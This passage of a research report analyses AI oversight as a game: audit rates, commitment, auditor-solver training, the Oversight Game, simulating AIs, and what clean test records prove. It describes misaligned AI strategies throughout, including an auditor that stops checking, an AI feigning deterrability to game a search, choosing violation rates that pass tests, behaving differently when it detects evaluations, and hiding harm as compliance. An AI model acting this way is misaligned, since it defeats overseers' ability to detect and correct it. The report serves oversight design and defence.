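Unjustified *distrust* can last in the same way. An overseer who wrongly believes that an AI would misuse write access to a database, and so never grants it, won't discover the mistake.

The usual remedy is to test beliefs by auditing at random, even when an audit seems pointless. An overseer that audits 5% of rounds loses 0.05 a round to auditing. If the AI violates every time, the overseer misses 19 violations on average before it first catches one, for a loss of 190. At 1% it would miss 99. A drill can test the stop order too, although an AI that recognises a drill may behave differently in a real emergency.

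### An auditor and a solver that train together

Agarwal and colleagues ran into both problems, the lack of a stable equilibrium and an auditor that stopped looking, while training two language models against each other. In symbols, the mixed equilibrium of their game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor is

probability of an aligned answer = (c − k) / (c + f)

probability of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

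Here c is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, k is the cost of an audit and f is the penalty for a false alarm. Ω is what the solver gains from a misaligned answer if nobody checks it, r_A is its reward after a good verdict or no audit, and r_M is its lower reward after a bad verdict.

A designer can put the equilibrium anywhere by choosing these rewards. But the models may be unable to reach it by changing their weights, and it is generally unstable, like the equilibrium in the gradient steps above. The outcome the designer wants most, aligned answers and no audits, isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose to keep changing the rewards during training to hold the models near that outcome.

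They tested this on programming, where tests can settle whether an answer is right. Both players were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The solver either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes a single test intended to make it fail or abstains. Each outcome has a value to the designer:

- 1 for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone
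- 0.5 for a wrong program that it catches
- 0.1 if the solver abstains
- −0.3 for a false alarm
- −1 for a wrong program that it misses

Training ran for 80 cycles. In each, the solver trained for 75 steps against a frozen auditor, then the auditor trained for 75 steps against a frozen solver. Before each cycle, a controller picked one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently produced high value but sometimes trying others.

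Hallucination rate here means the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. On 200 held-out tasks, it fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with the controller. It ended at 60.8% with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, 59.8% with a fixed version of the default reward table, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone. The reported 52% reduction is relative to 59.8%, the lowest of these baselines. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.75% with the controller and 84% with the right-or-wrong reward.

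Much of the gain came from the solver declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench task, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the original model. Its abstentions were well chosen, since it failed 99% of the tasks it would otherwise have skipped. But it abstained so often on LiveCodeBench that its total value to the designer was lower than the original model's.

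The experiment is weak evidence that *changing* the rewards was what helped. Each method had only one training run. The controller could choose from eight tables, while only one of the two fixed baselines with an auditor used a table the controller had been built around, so a good fixed table might have done as well. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the controller's final estimates put the default table among the best, but those estimates came from models that had already trained under the other tables.

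The auditor also seems to have mattered less by the end of training than the theory suggests. The final solver scored an average value of 0.176 with the untrained auditor and 0.213 with the final auditor, while the two untrained models together scored −0.053.

The failure under the default table may be the most instructive result. By cycle 46, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time, and the value to the designer stayed negative throughout. Agarwal and colleagues explain that auditing stopped being worthwhile once correct programs became common. That can't be the whole explanation, because the solver still submitted wrong programs in about 60% of samples on held-out tasks. In a simple model, that many errors would lead the auditor to resume testing. But an auditor that almost never writes a test has little chance to learn that testing is worthwhile. If that's what happened, the pair got stuck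 in something like a self-confirming equilibrium.

One proposed safeguard for future systems would keep an auditor from doing well by staying quiet about another model's errors. The auditor sends suspicious answers to a judge, and a random share of the other answers goes to the judge as well. If the judge finds an error that the auditor didn't report, it can count against both the auditor and the model that gave the answer. The random checks also keep giving the designer evidence about answers that looked fine.

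### Changing the game so that learning converges

*The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati (2025), instead builds a game without cycles. It uses a potential game, which has a single function Φ of all players' policies. Whenever one player changes its policy, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Every change that improves a player's own payoff therefore also raises Φ, so a series of such changes can't return to where it started.

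In a potential game, when players switch strategies one at a time and end up where they started, their gains must add up to zero. The audit game does not meet this condition. When the overseer is not auditing and the AI is complying, the AI gains 2 by switching to a violation. The overseer then gains 9 by starting to audit, the AI gains 8 by going back to compliance, and the overseer gains 1 by stopping its audits. This returns both to where they started, with total gains of 20.

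In Overman and Bayati's game, an existing AI with fixed weights proposes actions. A new control layer chooses whether to *play* or *ask*, as in Tong's version, but the human chooses at the same time whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the layer choosing to ask.

Their main theorem says that if switching from ask to play in some situation doesn't lower the AI's payoff, it doesn't lower the human's either. It needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a potential game, so each side's payoff is the sum of a shared term Φ and a private term that depends only on the other side's policy. The second, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's private term doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit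 from being asked. The theorem follows because the AI's switch can't change its own private term. If its payoff hasn't fallen, Φ hasn't fallen, and by assumption neither has the human's private term.

The easiest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a reward that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, then one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce oversight further on its own without risking safety. Players who follow their own payoff gradients are also guaranteed to end up close to *some* Nash equilibrium.

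The equilibrium they reach need not be the safe one. Suppose an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, as in the paper's first experiment. If the human always trusts, asking achieves nothing and adds a penalty of 0.1. If the AI always plays, overseeing does the same. Playing and trusting is therefore also an equilibrium when the AI's next action is unsafe, even though both players lose 50. With these numbers, that equilibrium is easy to avoid. Looking only at the current step, the AI does better by asking once the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and the human does better by overseeing once the AI asks more than 0.2% of the time. The cooperative game therefore still requires some mutual belief, though only a little, as in Tong's warehouse.

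In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an AI to cross a small grid world, then put lava across its route in three places. The simulated human knows which moves avoid the lava but not where the goal is, and when it intervenes it picks a safe move at random. Both players began by intervening about half the time. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the two ended up intervening in 28.2% of steps while still reaching the goal.

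The second experiment uses 144 scenarios in which an assistant must use tools to follow vague instructions. In one, it must give guests access to a smart lock without being sure who is on the list or how long they are staying. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one playing the AI and the other the human, were trained on 114 scenarios. Across ten runs, the AI player asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, while the human player oversaw 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones.

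These are good results for two learners with the same reward that start from a state in which both sometimes intervene. They are weak evidence about an AI that gains when the overseer loses. No person took part, and the scenarios are set up so that asking and overseeing together lead to a safe outcome. Overman and Bayati treat their assumptions as a specification that the designer should build in. A designer can give both players the same reward in training, but the finished control layer may not act on it, and a human supervisor has their own interests.

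They do work out what happens when the rewards match only approximately. If each side's private interests are worth at most κ per step, and γ is the weight each player gives to the next step relative to the current one, then the AI's switch from asking to playing can cost the human at most

4κ / (1 − γ)

In the grid world γ is 0.99, so the guarantee limits the loss to 400κ. A private interest of 0.125 per step, slightly more than the penalty for asking one question, raises that limit to 50, the penalty for stepping into the lava.

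## Does announcing the audit policy remove the problem?

An overseer can escape the cycles of the audit game by announcing a fixed audit rate and keeping to it whatever the AI does. Game theorists call this commitment. In a commitment equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) fixes a strategy first, and the other (the follower) sees it and best-responds.

Suppose the overseer commits to auditing 21% of rounds at random. A violation is then worth 2 − 10 × 0.21 = −0.1 to the AI on average, so the AI complies every time. The overseer's only loss comes from auditing, which makes its payoff −0.21, compared with −1 at the Nash equilibrium. It audits about as often as it does at that equilibrium, so nearly all of the gain comes from the AI no longer violating. (These calculations are again this report's own.) *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and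 Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as it would at a Nash equilibrium of the same game.

Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. If the AI's loss on being caught rises from 8 to 18, any audit rate above 10% deters it, so the overseer can halve its spending on audits while the AI still complies. Unlike the police in Tsebelis's model, a committed overseer chooses how far to cut audits, and can keep the rate just above the point where the AI is indifferent between complying and violating.

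Announcing the audit rate reduces what the analysis has to assume. Unlike in the Nash equilibrium, the overseer doesn't need to guess what the AI expects, and the AI doesn't need to know the overseer's payoffs. But the AI still has to observe the rate, believe it and best-respond to it, and the overseer has to know the AI's payoffs well enough to calculate the 20% threshold.

The AI's belief in the announcement may be the hardest of these to secure, because once the AI complies, each audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and catches nothing, which gives the overseer a reason to skip it. If the AI gives the announcement a 70% chance of being true and otherwise expects no audits, the overseer has to announce an audit rate of at least 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, to keep the rate the AI expects at the 20% needed for deterrence. If the AI gives the announcement less than a 20% chance, even a promise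 to audit every round won't deter violations.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, list what each assumption of their audit model buys and what changes without it. Their model is about people who might fake information, on a loan application for example, and a firm that chooses how often to verify it. If the firm commits to its audit rates and applicants observe them, an applicant doesn't fake when

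pΔ ≥ D

where p is the chance of detection, Δ is the gap between getting away with a fake and getting caught, and D is what faking would gain if nobody checked. In the audit game, Δ is 10 and D is 2, which gives the familiar 20% threshold.

If the audits are secret, the applicant's belief about p replaces p. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume this belief is no higher than the true rate, and conclude that in their one-shot model secrecy can't deter more than an announced audit at the same cost. But an AI could also overestimate the audit rate, as in the self-confirming equilibrium where it complied when nobody was auditing, though an overseer can't count on that mistake.

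### An AI that has seen twenty rounds

An AI that distrusts announcements can still look at past audits. Suppose it sees whether the overseer audited in each of 20 past rounds and assumes the observed audit rate is the true rate. It violates if the overseer audited in fewer than 4 of the 20 rounds.

With a true rate of 21%, the AI is misled about 37% of the time because it sees fewer than 4 audits. The overseer's payoff is then −0.21 − 10 × 0.79 × 0.37, or about −3.1, which is much worse than if the overseer had never tried to commit. With a true rate of 40%, the AI is misled only 1.6% of the time, and the overseer's payoff is about −0.5.

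The next table shows how this changes with the number of rounds the AI has seen. The figures for 200 and 2,000 rounds use a normal approximation.

| Rounds seen | Violations at a 21% audit rate | Overseer's payoff at 21% | Best audit rate | Overseer's payoff at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | −3.1 | 44% | −0.48 |
| 200 | 34% | −2.9 | 29% | −0.30 |
| 2,000 | 13% | −1.2 | 23% | −0.23 |
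| Unlimited | 0% | −0.21 | just above 20% | −0.20 |

An overseer that audits 21% of rounds does worse than at the Nash equilibrium even if the AI has seen 2,000 rounds, because a margin of one percentage point is too small compared with the sampling error. The overseer should choose its margin according to how many rounds the AI has seen. It should err on the high side, because an extra percentage point of auditing lowers its payoff by 0.01 a round, while an AI that wrongly concludes it can get away with a violation lowers it by 7.9.

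A heavier penalty also helps less when the AI has seen few rounds. When the loss is 18 and the AI has seen 20 rounds, the best audit rate falls from 44% to 31% instead of halving, because rarer audits are harder to notice.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, explain why the problem is so general. In their model, the follower sees a limited number of the leader's actions and best-responds to the frequencies it observed. They prove that in most games that aren't zero-sum, if the ideal commitment is random, the leader can't count on its payoff when the follower is even infinitesimally uncertain about what the leader is doing. The ideal commitment makes the follower indifferent between two responses, so a tiny error can lead it to choose the one the leader doesn't want. They propose shifting the commitment slightly so that the follower clearly prefers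 the response the leader wants. As the follower sees more actions, the leader can make this shift smaller, and its payoff approaches the ideal.

In a zero-sum game, by contrast, the follower's errors can only help the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, a leader who mixes two actions equally gets a payoff of 0.5 against a fully informed follower, but 0.75 on average against a follower who has seen a single action.

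Research on security games reached a similar split. These games model a defender who guards some of many targets at random, and an attacker who watches before choosing one. Airport police and the US Coast Guard have used strategies calculated this way. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, dropped the usual assumption that the attacker learns the defender's exact strategy, and gave it a prior belief that it updates with each observation. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, then asked whether defenders need special methods for such attackers. For zero-sum games, they mostly don't. If the attacker has *k* observations, and the defender has *m* guards who can each cover at most *d* targets, a defender who ignores the limit loses at most an amount of order

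√(ln(mdk) / k)

compared with one who plans for it. Blum and colleagues note that several deployed systems do use zero-sum payoffs. But they also construct a game that isn't zero-sum, in which ignoring the limit costs the defender nearly 1/2 on a scale from −1 to 1, even when *k* is large.

The audit game is of the second kind, because an AI that wrongly violates at a 21% audit rate loses 0.1, while the overseer loses 79 times as much.

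This is a problem for Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), who propose in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* using security games to decide which training data to audit, which domains human and AI reviewers should test, and which models to deploy where. They focus on people and institutions, such as annotators who corrupt training data, and avoid attributing agency to the AI. They concede that an attacker won't fully observe the audits, but defend the assumption as conservative because a policy that withstands partial leakage should also hold up in milder settings.

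Assuming a fully informed attacker is cautious in zero-sum games, where that attacker is the worst case, but not in the audit game. There, the 21% audit policy works perfectly against an AI that knows the rate but fails badly against one that has only seen 20 rounds. Kim and colleagues list partial observability among the open challenges, and it seems to belong near the top.

Followers can also misjudge the audit rate in a predictable direction. As Muthukumar and Sahai describe it, Pita and colleagues (2010) modelled attackers whose estimates are biased towards treating every option as equally likely, and found in experiments that defenders gained a lot by allowing for this. If an AI gave 30% weight to a 50% chance of an audit and 70% to the true rate, auditing just over 7% of the time would deter it. An overseer would need good evidence of that bias before relying on it.

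### Can any noise destroy commitment?

The AI in the last example assumed the record was accurate. A more sophisticated AI would also account for the overseer's incentives, which in theory makes the problem worse. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even the slightest noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the overseer's system has two settings, one that audits 21% of rounds and one that never audits. The AI sees a status light that shows the wrong setting 1% of the time. If the AI is certain that the overseer chose 21%, it will treat a "no audits" light as an error and comply anyway. The overseer can then switch the audits off and save 0.21 a round. So there is no equilibrium in which the overseer is certain to choose 21%. Making the light more accurate doesn't help, because an AI that is already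 certain learns nothing from an imperfect signal.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only equilibria without randomisation. His game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the commitment equilibrium when the noise is small. In the status-light game's mixed equilibrium, the overseer switches off the audits about once in 2,000 times. The AI always complies when the light shows audits, and violates about 2% of the time when it doesn't. The risk of these violations cancels what the overseer would save by switching off the audits, and the overseer's payoff is still about −0.21.

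Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found a similar result for games with more players. Except for special payoffs, a game with small noise has at least one equilibrium outcome close to an equilibrium outcome of the game without noise.

This solution requires the AI to know very accurately how often the overseer cheats. If the AI thought the overseer cheated once in 1,000 times, it would violate whenever the light showed no audits, but if it thought the rate was once in 10,000, it would never violate. The mixed equilibrium therefore again assumes that each side knows the other's strategy.

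A less sophisticated AI is easier to deal with here. If it believes the light, the overseer loses 0.29 a round by keeping its word and 9.9 by cheating, so keeping its word is the overseer's better choice. *The Fragility of Commitment* describes the same pattern in games where observing the leader has a cost. In many standard games, even a small cost makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the leader's choice were hidden, because a follower who is sure what it would see won't check. If the players sometimes make mistakes, as in a quantal response equilibrium, commitment regains its value.

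Costly observation doesn't always destroy the value of commitment, even when players are fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models a contest in which the second player can pay for a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves that value.

People don't seem to behave as Bagwell's argument predicts. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like his, which differed in how accurately the second player saw the first player's choice. The results did not support his prediction once players had experience. An AI that has seen too few audits is therefore probably a greater risk to an overseer than one that reasons that it should ignore them, although the experiment did not include AI players.

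### Finding the rate by trial

The other unknown is the AI's payoffs. An overseer that underestimates what the AI gains from a violation may commit to an audit rate too low to deter it.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) studied a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs and learns what to commit to by trying strategies and watching the responses. In the audit game, the overseer could use binary search to find the lowest audit rate at which the AI complies, without learning the AI's payoffs themselves. The AI complies when the overseer announces 50% and then 25%, but violates at 12.5%, so the overseer tries 18.75%, and so on. If the overseer finds out after each trial what the AI did, seven single-round trials narrow the threshold to between 19.5% and 20.3%, at a total expected loss of about 27.

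This works if the AI responds to each announcement on its merits. An AI that foresees the search can do better by pretending to be easy to deter. Suppose it complies whenever the announced rate is 5% or more. The same seven trials then lead the overseer to settle on 5.5%. The AI gives up about 3.6 in violations it could have profited from during the search, but afterwards each violation is worth 1.45 on average, so it recovers the sacrifice within three rounds. The overseer loses about 9.5 a round until it notices. (Pretending to be *hard* to deter gains the AI nothing, since a compliant AI gets 0 at any audit rate.)

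Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also mention the danger that agents who return each round might fake less than they otherwise would, in order to mislead the firm. A known remedy they point to is for the firm to delay acting on what it learns. If an AI values each round at 90% of the one before, a gain of 1.45 a round forever is worth 14.5 when it starts at once and about 0.07 when it starts 50 rounds later. With that delay, the AI would do better to take its payoff during the search. But the remedy depends on the AI being impatient, and an overseer may not know whether an AI's policy favours early payoffs.

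When every agent is new, the difficulty of learning depends on how much the agents differ. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure this difficulty by regret, the total shortfall over T rounds compared with the best fixed audit policy. They cite earlier work in which regret grows only with the logarithm of T when there is a single unknown threshold. Regret grows like √T if the thresholds are spread smoothly, with fewer at higher levels, and can grow like T^(2/3) if they are bunched at particular values. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,000 in the smooth case and 10,000 in the bunched case.

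A policy can also fail because the leader has assumed that followers break ties in its favour. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) instead assume that once an agency commits to audit rates for benefit claims, the applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

In Das and colleagues' two-type example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4, and an audit costs 1. An applicant entitled to 1 lies if 2 − 4p is greater than 1, where p is the share of large claims that the agency audits, so the threshold is 25%. Just above it, the agency's payoff is about 1.9 per applicant. At exactly 25%, the agency gets 0.25 in the worst equilibrium (calculated here from their payoffs). No audit rate is best, because any rate above 25% can be improved by moving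 slightly closer to 25%, but the payoff can drop sharply at 25% itself. Their algorithm allows a small margin and finds a policy as close to the ideal as the agency likes.

Their guarantee means the agency doesn't have to rely on a favourable equilibrium. It still assumes that applicants see the audit rates exactly and that the agency knows the payments and penalties, which is reasonable for an agency that sets both. An AI developer sets the training rewards, but can't be sure that the trained AI responds to those rewards rather than to something else.

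### Simulating the AI first

Announcing a policy lets the AI know the overseer's strategy. The overseer may also be able to learn the AI's strategy by running a copy of it and seeing what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other in this way.

In the paper's main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI made by the company Bobble. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each earn $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and walks away. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble makes it defect 7% of the time. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.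 But walking away without simulating is still an equilibrium.

If simulation gets cheaper, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent, but Bobble defects less often. If simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time.

The same thing happens in the audit game. Suppose the overseer can simulate the AI to find out what it is about to do, which lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.05. After simulating, the overseer audits only if the AI would violate. At equilibrium, the overseer simulates in 20% of rounds, the AI violates in about 0.6%, and the overseer's payoff is −0.06. That is better than the −0.2 it could get by committing to audits, and the overseer doesn't have to announce anything.

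Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes behave differently during evaluations. If an AI recognised half of its simulations and behaved well in them, the overseer would have to simulate 40% of rounds to deter it. If it recognised more than 80%, even simulating every round would not deter it.

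Randomness causes another difficulty. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider an AI whose random choices the simulator can't predict. Simulation then reveals only the *probability* that it will defect. (An overseer would in practice have to estimate even this from a finite number of runs.)

In a trust game much like the first, this removes the benefit entirely. Alice would gain 20 from cooperation and lose 100 if cheated, so once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than 83% of the time. Bob, who supplies the AI, can therefore set its cooperation rate just above that level. Alice then earns too little to cover the cost of simulating, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away. It helps if she can trust the AI partially, with less to gain and less to lose.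 Bob then has to keep the cooperation rate at about 88%, because below that she would switch to partial trust. Both can then profit if simulation is cheap enough.

In the audit game, knowing only the AI's probability of violating can be worse for the overseer than knowing nothing. An overseer that knows the AI violates in 9.9% of rounds, just under the 10% threshold, has no reason to audit. The AI then gains about 0.2 a round, and the overseer loses 0.99 plus the cost of the simulation. The simulation has made the AI the leader by letting the overseer observe its commitment. An overseer that controls the AI's random number generator could avoid this by giving the simulated copy the same random numbers and inputs as the original, which would reveal the AI's actual choice.

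## What can an overseer conclude from a finite sample of the AI's behaviour?

Before it deploys an AI, an overseer often has little more than a record of tests. Suppose it has run 1,000 tests without finding a violation and plans to use the AI 10,000 times. If the AI violates at a fixed rate p, independently in each round, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. At a rate of 0.3% that chance is just under 5%, so the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. This still allows for 30 violations in 10,000 uses. (Calculations without a named source are again this report's own.)

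Under the statistical rule of three, if an AI completes N trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174.

The 95% means that an AI with a rate of 0.3% or more would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular AI has such a rate could be higher or lower than 5%, because it also depends on how plausible such rates were before the tests.

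If the AI's policy is fixed, an overseer in the audit game needs very few tests. The overseer should not audit when violations happen in fewer than 10% of rounds, and 29 rounds without a violation are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. The overseer doesn't need to know the AI's payoffs or what the AI expects. But if the loss from a missed violation is 10,000 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the overseer needs 29,956 rounds without a violation.

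Kaur also calculates how much a clean record should change an overseer's beliefs. Suppose the overseer is deciding between two possible rates, one double the other. If they are 1% and 0.5%, then 520 clean prompts cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record cuts the odds by less than a quarter. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

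### What a clean record takes for granted

The 0.3% limit assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones, that the policy stays the same between testing and use, and that the overseer recognises every violation it sees. It also assumes independent tests, which is rarely true. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and an AI that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. By a standard correction, n tests in groups of m are worth about

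n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 1,000 tests come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 294. The upper limit then rises to about 1%, or 100 violations in 10,000 uses. (Kaur treats this use of the correction as a first approximation.)

Even the number of tests can be ambiguous. In its report on the model Claude 2, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases the model went wrong in about half of its responses. Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, but readers of the report can work out only the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, not the share of responses that were harmful.

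Software engineers have worried for much longer about how much a clean test record proves. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) raises the possibility that a fault in the test generator keeps it from ever producing the inputs on which the system fails. If so, further clean runs are no evidence of reliability, and the assessor needs other evidence to rule out such a fault. A few failures during testing can help, presumably because they show that the tests are able to find failures. Doubts only about whether the tests are independent of each other may matter less. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, under the prior beliefs it considers, a cautious assessor with such doubts can end up nearly as confident as one without them.

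Differences between test inputs and real ones are harder to correct for. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because a set of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation. But the 0.57% limit for AdvBench applies only to prompts like those in AdvBench. Without a further assumption, it implies no limit on the rate in real use.

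Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts, provided the overseer knows how skilled they are. Suppose a red team, whose job is to provoke violations, would get a harmful output from 90% of unsafe AIs and 10% of acceptable ones. If it tries and fails, the odds that the AI is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. In Kaur's comparison, an ordinary benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds that much at a 0.1% harm rate. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable AIs, a failed attempt lowers the odds by only a third. These success rates are hypothetical. To measure the rate against unsafe AIs, a developer would have to try its red team on a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how the testers did against them.

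An overseer that replaces the model every month can count last month's 1,000 clean tests as evidence about the new version only if it has some reason to think the two versions behave alike.

### An AI that takes the tests into account

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to this reasoning when the policy may depend on the tests. In its example, a company has built a coding assistant that might insert security vulnerabilities. The company will run 1,000 tests and deploy the assistant, for 10,000 uses, only if it finds no vulnerability. It initially assigns a 50% probability to the AI being misaligned, meaning that the AI prefers to insert vulnerabilities once deployed. Each vulnerability corresponds to a violation in the audit game.

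Suppose an overseer thinks an AI is 50% likely to be misaligned, then observes 1,000 actions without a violation. A naive safety case assumes that an aligned AI never violates and a misaligned one violates at a fixed rate, such as 1%. A misaligned AI would then have a 0.99^1000 chance of producing this clean record, or about 1 in 23,000, and the probability of misalignment would fall from 50% to about 1 in 23,000. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If a misaligned AI violated at a rate of 0.1%, it would produce a clean record 37% of the time, and the probability of misalignment would fall only to 27%.

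Next, Kovařík and colleagues let the AI choose its rate. It can't tell tests from real use and remembers nothing from one input to the next, but it knows how many tests there are. Each violation in use gives it a payoff of 1, and it gets 0 from complying or from not being deployed. It therefore chooses p to maximise

10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1000

which happens at p = 1/1001. The AI has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about 10 vulnerabilities on average.

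That prediction is very sensitive to the AI's payoffs. If complying in use gave the AI even a thousandth of what a violation does, it would never violate, because it would have too much to lose by failing the tests. If each compliant use lowered the AI's payoff by as much as a violation raises it, the AI would violate about half the time and almost certainly fail the tests.

A mistake by the AI about the number of tests matters less. If it thought there were 100, it would violate in about 1% of rounds and almost certainly fail. If it thought there were 10,000, it would pass 90% of the time but violate only about once in 10,000 uses. Both mistakes reduce the harm the company should expect. Assuming that the AI knows the overseer's strategy is therefore cautious here, although the same assumption was dangerous in the audit game with announced audits.

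A policy can fit the tests without the AI doing any reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted to prevent digital organisms from replicating fast, and checked for it during particular periods. The organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times. A developer who keeps discarding versions of an AI that fail a test may similarly select for one that behaves well only under test conditions.

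The company's position is much worse if the AI can sometimes recognise real use. Suppose that on a few real inputs the AI sees something that could never appear in a test, and that all other real inputs look the same as test inputs. The AI can then comply whenever it is unsure and violate only when it is certain, and the company will see no violations however many tests it runs. With the payoffs above, this is the AI's best strategy once it can recognise more than about one real use in 1,000. At that point it passes testing every time instead of 37% of the time, and still violates about 10 times in real use.

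The company may also be unable to recognise some harm. Kovařík and colleagues give the AI an extra option that serves its aims somewhat less well than an open violation but looks exactly like compliance. A misaligned AI would take this option instead of complying whenever it wasn't violating openly, so a clean record would show only that the AI had avoided the violations the company knew how to find.

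### A limit on harm that needs no theory of the AI

The company can limit the expected harm without knowing why the AI violates. With N tests and M planned uses, an AI with violation rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^N and then commits Mp violations on average. Before testing, the expected number of violations in use is therefore

M p (1 − p)^N

The table gives this for 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses.

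| Violation rate | Chance of passing | Violations in use if it passes | Expected violations before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.03% | 74% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

An AI that violates often will probably fail the tests, and one that violates rarely does little harm. The worst case lies in between. Since (1 − p)^N is never more than e^(−Np), and x e^(−x) is never more than 1/e, the expected number of violations is never more than

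M / (eN)

which is 3.7 here. It makes no difference whether p comes from a plan, a bug or sabotage, or whether the AI has heard of the tests. The strategic AI of Kovařík and colleagues chooses almost exactly the worst rate, so an equilibrium analysis of their game gives the same number. The limit holds without the equilibrium, though, and an overseer with no idea of the AI's payoffs can use it.

The 3.7 is an average over all outcomes, including those where the AI fails and the company never deploys it. The expected harm can be much higher once an AI has passed. After deployment, an AI with a violation rate of 0.1% commits 10 violations on average, and one with a rate of 1%, which would have to be very lucky to pass, commits 100.

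Software engineers have a similar limit, which *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) credits to Bishop. A bug that causes failures at rate λ goes unnoticed through a period of use t with probability e^(−λt), so it adds at most 1/(et) to the expected later failure rate, whatever λ is. For K bugs the limit is K/(et), because finding one bug doesn't remove the others. The company's limit doesn't grow with the number of faults, since a single violation stops deployment. If a developer instead patches each violation and deploys anyway, the engineers' limit applies. With 20 separate faults, the limit rises from 3.7 to 74, even if every patch works.

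Repeated attempts also weaken the limit. Each time the company retrains a failed AI and tests it on new inputs, the AI has another chance to pass by luck, so ten attempts raise the limit to 37. If the company keeps trying until an AI passes, the test provides no useful limit.

Imperfect detection is easy to include. If a test reveals a violation with probability *d*, the AI passes with probability (1 − dp)^N, and the limit becomes

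M / (edN)

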